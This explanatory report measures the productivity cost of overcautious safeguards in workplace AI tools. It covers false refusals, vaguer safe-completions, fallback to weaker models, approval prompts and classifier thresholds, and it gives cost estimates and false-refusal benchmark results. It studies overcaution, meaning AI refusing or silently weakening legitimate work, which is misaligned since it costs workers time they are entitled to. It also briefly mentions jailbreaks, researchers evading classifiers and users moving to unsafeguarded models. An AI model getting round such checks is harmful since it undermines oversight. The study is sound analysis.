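# Measuring the Productivity Cost of Overcautious Security in Workplace AI Tools

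## What overcaution in workplace AI tools is and why its cost goes unrecorded

Many people now do part of their work with an AI assistant, either a chatbot that drafts and explains or a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits programs. The companies that build these tools and the employers that buy them add safeguards that limit what the tools will do. These are meant to prevent misuse such as cyberattacks, accidents such as a deleted database, and leaks of confidential data. Safeguards are overcautious when they hinder legitimate work. For example, a worker asks for something lawful and harmless and gets a refusal, a less complete answer or a delay. The productivity cost of overcaution is the time and quality of work that people lose this way, and it rarely appears in any report.

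./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from November, is a senior product engineer's account of an ordinary case. The engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether a product had any security weaknesses that would be easy to fix. Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and the engineer agreed to it, but then a safeguard stopped the work. Anthropic offers exemptions for security work, but the engineer did not want to submit an identity document and wait several days for a possible refusal. The engineer switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. GLM confirmed the flaw, helped to fix it and checked the repair. This is one angry account without a transcript, and it leaves unclear which of several possible safeguards stopped the work.

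### Where caution acts

Part of the caution sits in the model itself. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and for years the training taught a binary choice between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, described the replacement that OpenAI built into its model GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model produces answers and receives a score for each, the score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, helpfulness and safety:

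r = h × s

Suppose, hypothetically, that a full, specific answer has h = 1, but the grader rates it borderline and gives it s = 0.4. That answer earns 0.4, while a general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the general answer. The model therefore learns to be vague on sensitive subjects, and how vague it becomes depends on how strictly the grader scores safety.

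A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the model, that checks requests and answers and can stop or redirect them. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers on its Fable models, the most capable it offers to the general public, check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and content from connected services. An analyst can therefore trigger a block with a document that someone else wrote.

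Training and classifiers restrict a model independently, so removing one may change little. OpenAI, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), acknowledged that its system-level safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work" and offered approved defenders its model GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards. The model still refuses some requests, such as penetration tests (authorised mock attacks) on live systems, because it is still trained to refuse them.

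Employers add their own filters, often to keep confidential data from leaving the company. Microsoft sells one for Copilot, the assistant in its office software. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* explains that Copilot returns no response when a prompt contains a type of information the employer has marked as sensitive. Microsoft ships its default policy in simulation mode, which only logs matches. This lets an employer see how often the filter would fire before it stops anyone, which few other safeguards allow.

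AI agents use approval prompts, which ask a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. Claude Code originally asked before every file write and shell command. This default was safe, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* conceded that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. In August 2026, the company began replacing most of these prompts with an automated check by default, at first only for individual and small-team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). If the check blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the manual prompts return.

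### What the worker meets

The easiest form of overcaution to recognise is an outright refusal, which is a false refusal when the request was legitimate and harmless in its context. The trigger can have little to do with any danger. Anthropic's API, which companies use to build its models into their own software, refuses prompts that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* identifies output templates with a "reasoning" field as a common cause of these refusals. A developer may have added the field simply to make results easier to check.

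Degraded output is harder to spot because the worker still gets an answer, but a safeguard has made it vaguer, shorter or weaker. Yuan and colleagues gave the example of a request for the current, battery type, lead length and circuit resistance needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. GPT-5 withheld the figures, recommended the relevant safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers. A licensed fireworks technician would have to find every number elsewhere. This answer disclosed the omission, but a general answer without such a notice looks like the best the model can do. The approach has spread beyond one company's training method. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test of how models handle requests with both good and bad uses, also treats "constrained or reframed assistance" as the proper response to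 such requests.

In a fallback, the system automatically sends a flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic's apps show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that produced it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the classifier may fire again if the flagged message is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, but then a flagged message pauses the conversation until they edit it or choose another model, which interrupts them much like an approval prompt.

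Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard against requests to help develop frontier language models, the most advanced kind. The launch documentation, which software developer Simon Willison (2026) excerpted on his blog, said the safeguard would be invisible to the user and would make the model less effective without switching to another model. After an outcry, Anthropic reversed course within days and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026). Its explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, has some merit. People can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and affect fewer innocent requests. But someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer has no reason to look for a better one elsewhere, and may spend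 hours on bad advice.

Access conditions burden users before they make any request. A trusted access programme gives vetted users a model with fewer blocks. For Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individual applicants need a government-issued photo ID and possibly a live selfie, while organisations also supply registration details and attest to security controls such as replacing access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide in two days for defensive work and two weeks for offensive testing, where demand has slowed reviews. Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data, which is a serious obstacle for firms with confidentiality duties. The company has announced an alternative, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic warns that approved members may still meet refusals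 and blocks on permitted work. OpenAI's programme similarly requires identity verification, monitoring and, for individual accounts, hardware security keys.

### Errors and intended blocks

People use "overcaution" to mean two things. In one case, a safeguard is triggered by a request that its own rules allow. In the other, it works as its designers intended and blocks a dual-use request, whose answer would help both a legitimate professional and an attacker. Anthropic has published unusually detailed rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, with four categories of use.

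| Category | Examples | Intended treatment | Status of a block under these rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, log tampering | Block | Correct |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until better access controls exist | Correct |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block "a large fraction" | Deliberate precaution |
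| Benign | Fixing simple or known flaws, debugging, log analysis | Allow | False positive |

The engineer's one-line repair belongs in the bottom row, so if those rules applied, the block was probably an error. The second complaint in the same blog post is that Claude refuses to help the engineer find out whether someone could adapt newly public attack code for a widely used component to work against the company's own services. Adapting attack code is exploit development, which the classifiers block on purpose. The engineer had the same aim in both cases, and getting an answer in the second may matter more for the company's security.

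A vendor's false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a safeguard flags, normally counts only the blocks that the vendor considers errors. For example, a security team might send 100 legitimate requests in a week, 60 for contracted penetration tests and 40 for routine maintenance. If the classifier blocks all 60 penetration test requests and 2 maintenance requests, the team loses 62 of its 100 requests. The vendor's rules treat the 60 blocks as intended, so its false positive rate is 2 in 40, or 5 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a manager who reads the 5 per cent as a measure of lost work will underestimate the loss by a factor of about twelve.

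In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic defined false positives as cases where the classifier fires on content outside its intended scope. It narrowed the classifier so that fewer health and teaching questions would trigger it, but kept virology, toxicology and molecular design within scope. If a toxicologist's requests all fall back to a weaker model, none of them count as false positives, because the classifier is meant to fire on toxicology. Anthropic says openly that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

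### The safety margin

Some blocks fit neither description neatly, because the developer expects them and still regards many of them as mistakes. Requests can be arranged in a row, from plainly harmless on the left to plainly dangerous on the right. A classifier draws a boundary and blocks everything to the right of it. Because the classifier cannot identify exactly where danger begins, the developer moves the boundary some way to the left. The probably harmless requests that this blocks are the safety margin. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic used a similar picture to explain that it had made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users. Moving the boundary back to the right lets through more harmless requests, but also more dangerous ones. Only a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dangerous ones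 can reduce both kinds of mistake.

A wide margin can be rational. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the damage if a harmful request gets through, and C the damage from blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less expected damage than allowing when p × H exceeds (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (C + H). If letting a harmful request through would do 10,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is just below 1 in 10,000, and the developer should block even a request that is 99.9 per cent likely to be harmless. A ratio that large is easy to defend for requests for help with a biological weapon.

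Anthropic gave two further reasons. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards, get only slightly beyond the boundary, so if the margin is wide, the requests they get through are still harmless. A broad classifier also takes less time to build than a precise one. Anthropic said that waiting for a better biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months.

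Outside pressure also encourages overcaution. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Its own tests showed that weaker, freely available models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a stricter classifier, accepting that this would flag harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. One publicised miss had taken the company's main product offline for nearly three weeks, while the extra flags caused small disruptions for a great many users.

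Both inputs to the calculation are open to dispute. The ./techtipsy engineer objects that criminals use models without safeguards, in which case a block prevents little damage and H is small. Anthropic partly agrees where finding vulnerabilities is concerned. It considers it beneficial for Fable to find and fix flaws that many widely available models can find, and it aims to block searches for flaws that other models would miss. The case for a wide margin is therefore strongest at the frontier of capability and weak for routine work. A developer sees C in complaints and cancelled subscriptions, but the customer loses the hours, and a developer that has never seen those hours counted will probably set C too low.

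### Why the loss leaves no record

When one of Anthropic's classifiers refuses a request, the customer's program receives an HTTP 200 response, the code web servers use for success. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that monitoring only error rates will miss these refusals. The response does include a marker that companies can count. But when the model itself declines or gives a vague answer, its reply arrives as ordinary text without that marker.

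Even a careful count of refusals misses some of the affected work. After a flagged API request falls back to a weaker model, the system can send later requests in the same conversation straight to that model for about an hour. No model refuses those later requests, so the count leaves them out. A company would have to record which model produced each answer to see how much work the first flag affected.

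Workers' responses to a refusal hide more of the loss. Anthropic advises users to edit the message and retry, or to clear the conversation. If the third wording works, the log records a successful request but not the minutes spent finding that wording or explaining the task again. Other workers move the task to another tool, account or method (displacement), sometimes one their employer has not approved (shadow AI). The first vendor then sees a flagged request followed by no further activity, just as it would if an attacker had given up.

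No single party has all the information needed to measure this cost. The vendor can count flags, and Anthropic has published some figures on Fable 5's fallbacks, but the vendor does not know what the task was worth or how long it was delayed. The employer knows its wage bill and deadlines, but seldom knows which delays began with a refusal. The worker knows about both the refusal and the delay it caused, but can report them only through a feedback button, which helps improve the next version of the classifier but does not help the worker meet the current deadline.

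The cost of overcaution is hardest to detect among people who have stopped asking. If a biologist reads Anthropic's advice that Fable models are "not recommended for professional biology research" and never opens one, there is no refusal, fallback or complaint to record. If enough specialists do the same, the measured rate of false refusals falls, and the safeguard appears to have improved.

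## How an error rate becomes hours and money

Published figures on overcaution are mostly error rates, such as the share of requests that a classifier blocks, but an employer wants to know how many hours its staff lose. To work that out from an error rate, it needs to know how many requests staff make, how many of the blocked ones were harmless and what staff do after a block. Few employers know all of this, so the calculations below combine published figures with invented ones, which are labelled as invented.

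### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that an AI service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that its classifier flags 99 per cent of the harmful requests and 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones (all figures are invented). It then flags 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so its flag precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only about 2 per cent. Precision is low because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so even a 0.5 per cent error rate produces thousands of false flags.

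*Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) discusses a classic version of this problem. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2 per cent chance of being ill, even if the test never misses a case, but people tend to overlook how rare the disease is. Counting whole people or whole requests, as above, makes this mistake less likely. Specialists make it too. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that gave far more false alarms than the researchers expected when they ran it on a live stream from many clients. They later traced the excess to the rarity of real attacks.

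For the same reason, a precision measured on a test set can mislead. *StepShield* (2026), a test of methods for detecting AI agents that go rogue, calculated a precision of about 60 per cent for a detector that catches 95.4 per cent of rogue runs and wrongly flags 5.6 per cent of the others. The precision is that high because 8.1 per cent of the runs in the test set were rogue. If only 1 run in 10,000 were rogue, the same detector's precision would be below 0.2 per cent.

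A classifier with low precision can still be worth using. The hypothetical classifier blocks about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops, which is worthwhile if a harmful request does more than 50 times as much damage as a false block. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same comparison to deciding whether to release a model.

The number of false blocks for each catch depends on where the developer sets the classifier's threshold. The table shows three hypothetical thresholds applied to the same million requests.

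| Threshold | Harmful requests caught (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 99 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Lenient | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one catches one more harmful request and blocks 15,000 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful request does more than 15,000 times the damage of a false block. Moving from the middle threshold to the lenient one lets through 4,000 more harmless requests and nine more harmful ones, which is worthwhile if that ratio of damage is below about 440. At a ratio of 1,000, the strict threshold seems worthwhile because it averages 200 false blocks per catch, but its last catch added 15,000 false blocks.

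Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a real example of the trade-off between false blocks and missed dangers. It describes the automated check that replaced most approval prompts in Anthropic's coding agent. A fast first stage, used alone, wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of real dangerous ones. With a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first flags, false blocks fell to 0.4 per cent and misses rose to 17 per cent. The 0.4 per cent figure is based on 10,000 actions by Anthropic's employees, but the 17 per cent figure is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so it is much less certain.

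Limiting a classifier to few false positives can make it miss many harmful cases. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested a safety classifier with its threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless cases. The classifier caught 40.0 per cent of harmful cases without reasoning but only 13.8 per cent when it reasoned before deciding, although reasoning improved its overall accuracy. A threshold may also miss its target on new requests. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) used only 250 harmless prompts to tune thresholds to a limit on refusals, and the refusal rate exceeded that limit on prompts held back from the tuning.

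### Requests, sessions and agent runs

A rate per request understates how often people are blocked. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic's newer classifier system against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05 per cent of production traffic, while its predecessor had refused 0.38 per cent. These figures include correct flags, so the false positive rates are somewhat lower.

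If each request has a probability f of being blocked, the chance of at least one block in n requests is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In a hypothetical session of 100 requests, a block rate of 0.05 per cent per request gives a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one block. The predecessor's rate gives a 32 per cent chance. The formula assumes that blocks are independent, but in practice they cluster, because a session about a sensitive subject contains many similar requests. Clustering leaves the average at 0.05 blocks per session but concentrates them in fewer sessions. If all the blocks fell in 1 per cent of sessions, those sessions would average five blocks each.

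The effect is larger for agents, because a safeguard may check every step. An agent run with 200 checked steps and a 0.1 per cent chance of a false block at each step (both figures are invented) has an 18 per cent chance of at least one interruption. *DreamGuard* (2026), which tests a guardrail for agents, counts a safe run as a false positive if the guardrail intervenes at any point. A vendor could therefore describe the same safeguard as 99.9 per cent accurate on harmless steps or as disrupting nearly a fifth of harmless runs. At Anthropic's false-block rate of 0.4 per cent per action, 55 per cent of runs with 200 checked actions would have at least one false block.

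Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's product blog, reports that one team at the software company Gusto found a block in about 10 per cent of its session transcripts. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the check works without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure would also match the 0.4 per cent rate if sessions averaged about 26 checked actions and every block were a mistake. It counts correct and mistaken blocks together, so it supports neither reading.

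The loss from a false block depends on whether the agent can recover. According to Anthropic, a false block in Claude Code typically leads to one retry. But when no person is available to take over, the program ends the run once it reaches the limit on blocks. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m., and the engineer found three sets of code changes in the morning. If false blocks had ended that run at 11 p.m., the engineer would have lost six hours of the agent's work and learned of it only the next day. Even when the agent can retry, it does not always complete the task. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports that adding a guard to Claude Code cut the completion rate for harmless work from 49 to 42 per cent.

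### The cost of one false block

Economists would ask what a user would pay to avoid a refusal. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, built this into a formula for the cost of a query in dollars:

cost = fee + (price of delay × seconds) + price of error (if the answer is wrong) + price of abstention (if there is no answer)

The price assigned to a refusal strongly affects how cautious a system should be. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, score a correct answer as +1, a wrong answer as −L, and a refusal of an answerable question as −R, because the user may have to turn to customer support or another system. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering earns p − (1 − p) × L on average. The model should therefore answer when:

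p ≥ (L − R) / (1 + L)

In an invented example, a wrong answer loses 20 points. If a refusal loses nothing, the model should answer only when it is at least 95 per cent sure. If a refusal loses 10 points, 48 per cent is enough. Lei and colleagues study factual mistakes, whereas the designer of a safeguard against misuse would weigh the damage an attacker could do, but in both cases a developer who treats refusals as harmless will be too cautious. The paper's main setting uses R = 2 for every question. At work, the harm from a refusal varies more: it is small when a colleague knows the answer and large when a deadline is an hour away.

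An employer can estimate its average loss per block from what workers do next. Most will rephrase the request, switch to another tool or give up. The employer multiplies the probability of each response by the time or value lost, then adds the results.

A hypothetical company has 500 staff who each make 20 requests a day on 220 working days a year. Its safeguards falsely block 1 per cent of these requests.

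| Response to a false block (invented) | Share of blocks | Minutes lost | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | 60% | 3 | 1.8 |
| Switch tools | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
| Give up | 15% | 30 | 4.5 |
| All blocks | 100% | | 8.8 |

The staff make 2.2 million requests a year and get 22,000 false blocks. At 8.8 minutes each, the company loses about 3,200 hours a year, a little less than two full-time jobs. At $60 an hour, a wage Zellinger and Thomson use in one of their examples, each false block costs $8.80 and the yearly loss is about $194,000. Each worker loses less than two minutes a day on average, which helps explain why nobody complains to the finance department.

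Giving up accounts for 15 per cent of the blocks and just over half of the lost time. Data on how people actually respond would therefore improve the estimate considerably, and some exist for public chatbots. A model's answers vary at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to test whether a refusal made users less likely to send another message, comparing near-identical prompts and adjusting statistically for the remaining differences. For example, one request for an odd television plot appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4, which refused it nine times and complied once.

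In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and user group that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal cut the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. These estimates adjust for the fact that people who send risky prompts often leave early whatever the model replies. For Koala-13b, an early open-weight model, the adjustment shrank the gap from 21 points to 3.

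Among users who wrote again after a refusal, 58 per cent of the non-empty messages retried or rephrased the request, and another 20 per cent used jailbreak-style tactics. Kireyev's 58 per cent does not support the invented 60 per cent, which covers everyone who meets a block, because it excludes users who left. In the largest group, only about 36 to 41 per cent of users wrote again even after the model had answered them, so the share of all refused users who rephrased is well below 58 per cent. The logs do not record whether those who left gave up or opened another tool.

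The setting also differs from an office. Kireyev studied only prompts with at least some moderation risk, on research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers. Someone who needs a contract clause by noon will probably persist longer than these users. An employer that keeps its staff's chat logs could repeat the analysis on them for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, though the method works poorly on the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 per cent of the risky prompts, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate.

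### Which inputs matter most

The loss is proportional to the number of requests and to the block rate, so doubling either doubles the loss. Doubling the time lost by giving up adds 51 per cent to the loss, compared with 28 per cent for the time to switch tools and 20 per cent for the time to rephrase. Some inputs are also more uncertain than others, so the next table changes them one at a time, each across a range that an employer might find plausible. The ranges are invented, except for the lowest block rate, which Cunningham and colleagues reported.

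| Input | Worked example | Range | Hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block rate | 1% | 0.05% to 2% | 160 to 6,450 |
| Minutes lost by giving up | 30 | 5 to 120 | 1,850 to 8,180 |
| Share who give up instead of rephrasing | 15% | 5% to 30% | 2,240 to 4,710 |
| Minutes to switch tools | 10 | 5 to 20 | 2,770 to 4,140 |
| Minutes to rephrase | 3 | 1 to 6 | 2,790 to 3,890 |

The cost estimate depends mostly on the block rate and the value of abandoned work. An employer can improve it by counting false blocks and asking the people who gave up what they had been trying to do. Timing how long people take to rephrase their requests would add little.

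Several inputs can also be wrong at once. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) handles this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws every uncertain input at random from its range and reports the spread of results. An employer could learn that its loss probably lies between, say, 1,000 and 8,000 hours, and that may be precise enough to act on. Zellinger and Thomson found that the best choice of model often stays the same over a wide range of prices, and the same may hold for an employer's decision. If enrolling in a trusted access programme would pay for itself at a loss of 1,000 hours, the employer can enrol without a more exact estimate.

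The minutes lost per block also depend on what the safeguard does when it fires. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that predicts which answers from a clinical AI system users will reject. To withhold answers, the researchers chose a threshold that produced only three false positives in the test set. They accepted many more false positives for warnings, because a needless warning disrupts the user less than a missing answer. With warnings, they caught 94 to 99 per cent of the answers that users went on to reject.

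*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) applies a similar idea to office agents, with a guard that can let an action proceed, refuse it or ask the user. The operator sets the threshold by hand to suit its tolerance for risk. Each question takes little time, but the time adds up. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, so nearly all of these interruptions leave the agent's action unchanged. Answering 100 prompts a day at five seconds each (both figures are invented) would take a developer about 31 hours a year, nearly five times the 6.5 hours that the average worker in the example loses to false blocks.

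### What the sum leaves out

The worked example counts only requests that people made, so it misses the ones they no longer make. If earlier refusals led the 500 staff to make 2 per cent fewer requests, and each missing request would have saved four minutes (both figures are invented), the company would lose another 2,900 hours, almost as many as in the original calculation. There is little real evidence on this. Kireyev measured only whether people continued the same conversation, but cites work by Li and colleagues on a banking chatbot, where a single failed exchange preceded about 45 per cent of long-term abandonments.

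Weaker answers that nobody notices are also missing. Users don't rephrase their requests after such an answer, so its cost appears later, as a mistake. In Zellinger and Thomson's terms, this is the price of error rather than the price of abstention, and the first can be much higher than the second. For medical diagnosis, they use malpractice data to estimate the price of error at $333, multiplying an average payout of about $500,000 by a roughly 1 in 1,500 chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. One such error costs as much as 38 false blocks in the worked example, and the estimate excludes harm to the patient.

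An average also hides who bears the loss. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends weighting a model's rate of harmful answers on each kind of request by how common that kind is in real use. False blocks need the same weighting because their rate varies greatly by subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the predecessor system with the 0.38 per cent refusal rate, reported false positives on 1.5 per cent of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test and on 26 per cent of those from a much harder one. The rate for the harder questions fell as the researchers enlarged the classifier, so newer systems may do better.

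Suppose that 10 of the company's 500 staff are chemists who face that 26 per cent error rate, and the other 490 face a rate of 0.5 per cent (an invented mix). The company's average is still about 1 per cent and its total loss still about 3,200 hours. But each chemist loses about 46 minutes a day, while each of the other staff loses less than one minute. The chemists are 2 per cent of the staff and account for half of the loss. Their share is probably higher still, since rewording seldom helps when a classifier blocks the subject itself, and more of them will give up.

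The choice of model can matter as much as the job. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen genetic sequences for hazards. Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with every harmless sequence, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 per cent. A company that picks one model for everybody may cause a large loss in one laboratory without visibly changing the company's overall block rate.

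Policies that weigh requests by their frequency can add to this imbalance. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers weigh the harm a single answer could do against the defensive benefit summed over all legitimate users. Their reasoning is that many defenders each gain a little, while a few capable attackers do most of the damage. The framework therefore rates how often legitimate users make a given request. An unusual request adds less to the total benefit and may also suggest malicious intent. This is a sensible guide to risk, but both effects make refusal more likely for a specialist whose legitimate work consists of unusual requests.

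Finally, the 30 minutes for giving up assume that the tool would have saved 30 minutes, which is wrong for anyone it would have slowed down. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes by hand and 20 with the tool, including the time to check its output. A block then adds 30 minutes. If checking and corrections bring the assisted time to 45 minutes, the block adds only 5, and if they bring it to 60, the block saves the worker 10 minutes (all invented figures).

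Casoria and colleagues make this comparison for security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. They calculate what the work costs without AI from the number of alerts, the time each takes and the analysts' wages. They then estimate the savings from AI and subtract its fees, the time spent checking its output and the cost of redoing what it got wrong. With the models and prices they considered, AI lost money in most configurations and paid off only where it was accurate, cheap to install and predictable. A block would have cost the employer little in the configurations where AI lost money.

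Where AI was worth the investment, the gain depended mainly on how much it could do without a person. For the most accurate models under low uncertainty, full autonomy raised the justifiable initial investment from about 10 per cent of baseline operating costs to between 80 and 90 per cent. Removing the cost of redoing failed work raised it only to 20 per cent. If this holds outside the simulation, safeguards that hand routine work back to a person are the most expensive ones for a well-run deployment.

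## Test sets that count refusals of harmless requests

An employer without a figure for its own block rate can look for one in a false-refusal test, in which researchers send a model requests they have judged harmless and count how many it refuses. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, so they supply much of the published evidence on overcaution. The refusal rates they report for 2026 models range from zero to more than 90 per cent. Much of that variation comes from which requests the testers chose, which safeguards were switched on and what counted as a refusal.

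### How to build one

Most tests use look-alike prompts, which are harmless but share words or themes with dangerous requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a program. Ordinary prompts would reveal little, because a model that refuses a third of look-alike prompts may never refuse to summarise a meeting.

The testers also need a rule for what counts as a refusal. Searching the answers for phrases such as "I can't help with" is fast but crude. A second language model can classify each answer instead, and people can check a sample of the results. The rule must also cover partial help, because a phrase search will miss degraded outputs, which contain no refusal. A fallback is even harder to detect, because the weaker model's answer may look complete.

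Finally, a good test includes a matching set of harmful requests. Without them, the test can't distinguish a model that answers everything from one that refuses only harmful requests, since both have a false refusal rate of zero.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) set the pattern with *XSTest*, which has 250 hand-written harmless prompts and 200 harmful counterparts. They sorted answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the harmless prompts. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless look-alikes, and added 600 harmful prompts as a check. *CyberSecEval 2*, by Bhatt and colleagues at Meta (2024), applied the idea to security work. It reports a "false refusal rate" on harmless requests that sound like hacking. Most models refused fewer than 15 per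 cent of these requests, but one of Meta's coding models refused about 70 per cent.

These early results suggested that safety came with more false refusals. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how safe a model was and how many harmless prompts it refused, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found practically no relation (a correlation of −0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. False refusal rates on OR-Bench ranged from 0.26 to 40.70 per cent, while several models almost never helped with anything harmful. The two studies used different models and different measures of safety, so the newer one does not refute the older. Still, its results mean that a buyer cannot take frequent refusals as a sign of a safe model, and may well find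 a model that rarely refuses harmless requests and rarely complies with harmful ones. Neither correlation shows what happens when a developer makes a particular model stricter.

The wording of a test can change its result substantially. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested older open-weight models on judging whether texts were offensive, and varied how strictly the prompt required an answer. With the least strict wording, Llama 2 13B refused 74 per cent of the time and Llama 3 8B 55 per cent. Several models refused less often when the wording was stricter. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the wording made little or no difference. A false refusal rate therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model, and a small gap between two models on one set of prompts may vanish on another.

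### What current models score

Developers now publish false refusal rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports tests using harmless and harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran each model through its API with no added instructions, and again with the system prompt, the standing instructions its consumer app adds to every conversation.

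| Model | Harmless requests refused (API) | Harmless requests refused (app) | Harmful requests handled safely (API) | Harmful requests handled safely (app) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

For Fable 5.1, at least, more caution brought more false refusals, though very few. Through the API, the model refused no harmless requests, but it handled the smallest share of requests in the matching harmful set safely. In many of the failures, it declined the explicit request and then gave related practical detail, for example on injecting drugs. Anthropic graded these answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. With the app's system prompt, the share of harmful requests handled safely rose by almost five percentage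 points, and the model refused about one harmless request in 300.

A score of zero also means the test has become too easy to show further improvement. The test counts only prompts that the model "declined to engage" with, so a vague answer to a harmless question may count as a success.

Refusal rates are higher for technical work. Anthropic gave each model 61 dual-use or harmless security tasks in Claude Code, such as scanning a network or analysing the output of a penetration test, and ran each task ten times. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards, helped in 98.4 per cent of runs and refused in 90.3 per cent of runs on a matching set of malicious tasks. Opus 5 helped in 99.7 per cent of runs but refused in only 83.6 per cent of the malicious ones. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its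 predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but refused more legitimate ones too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects.

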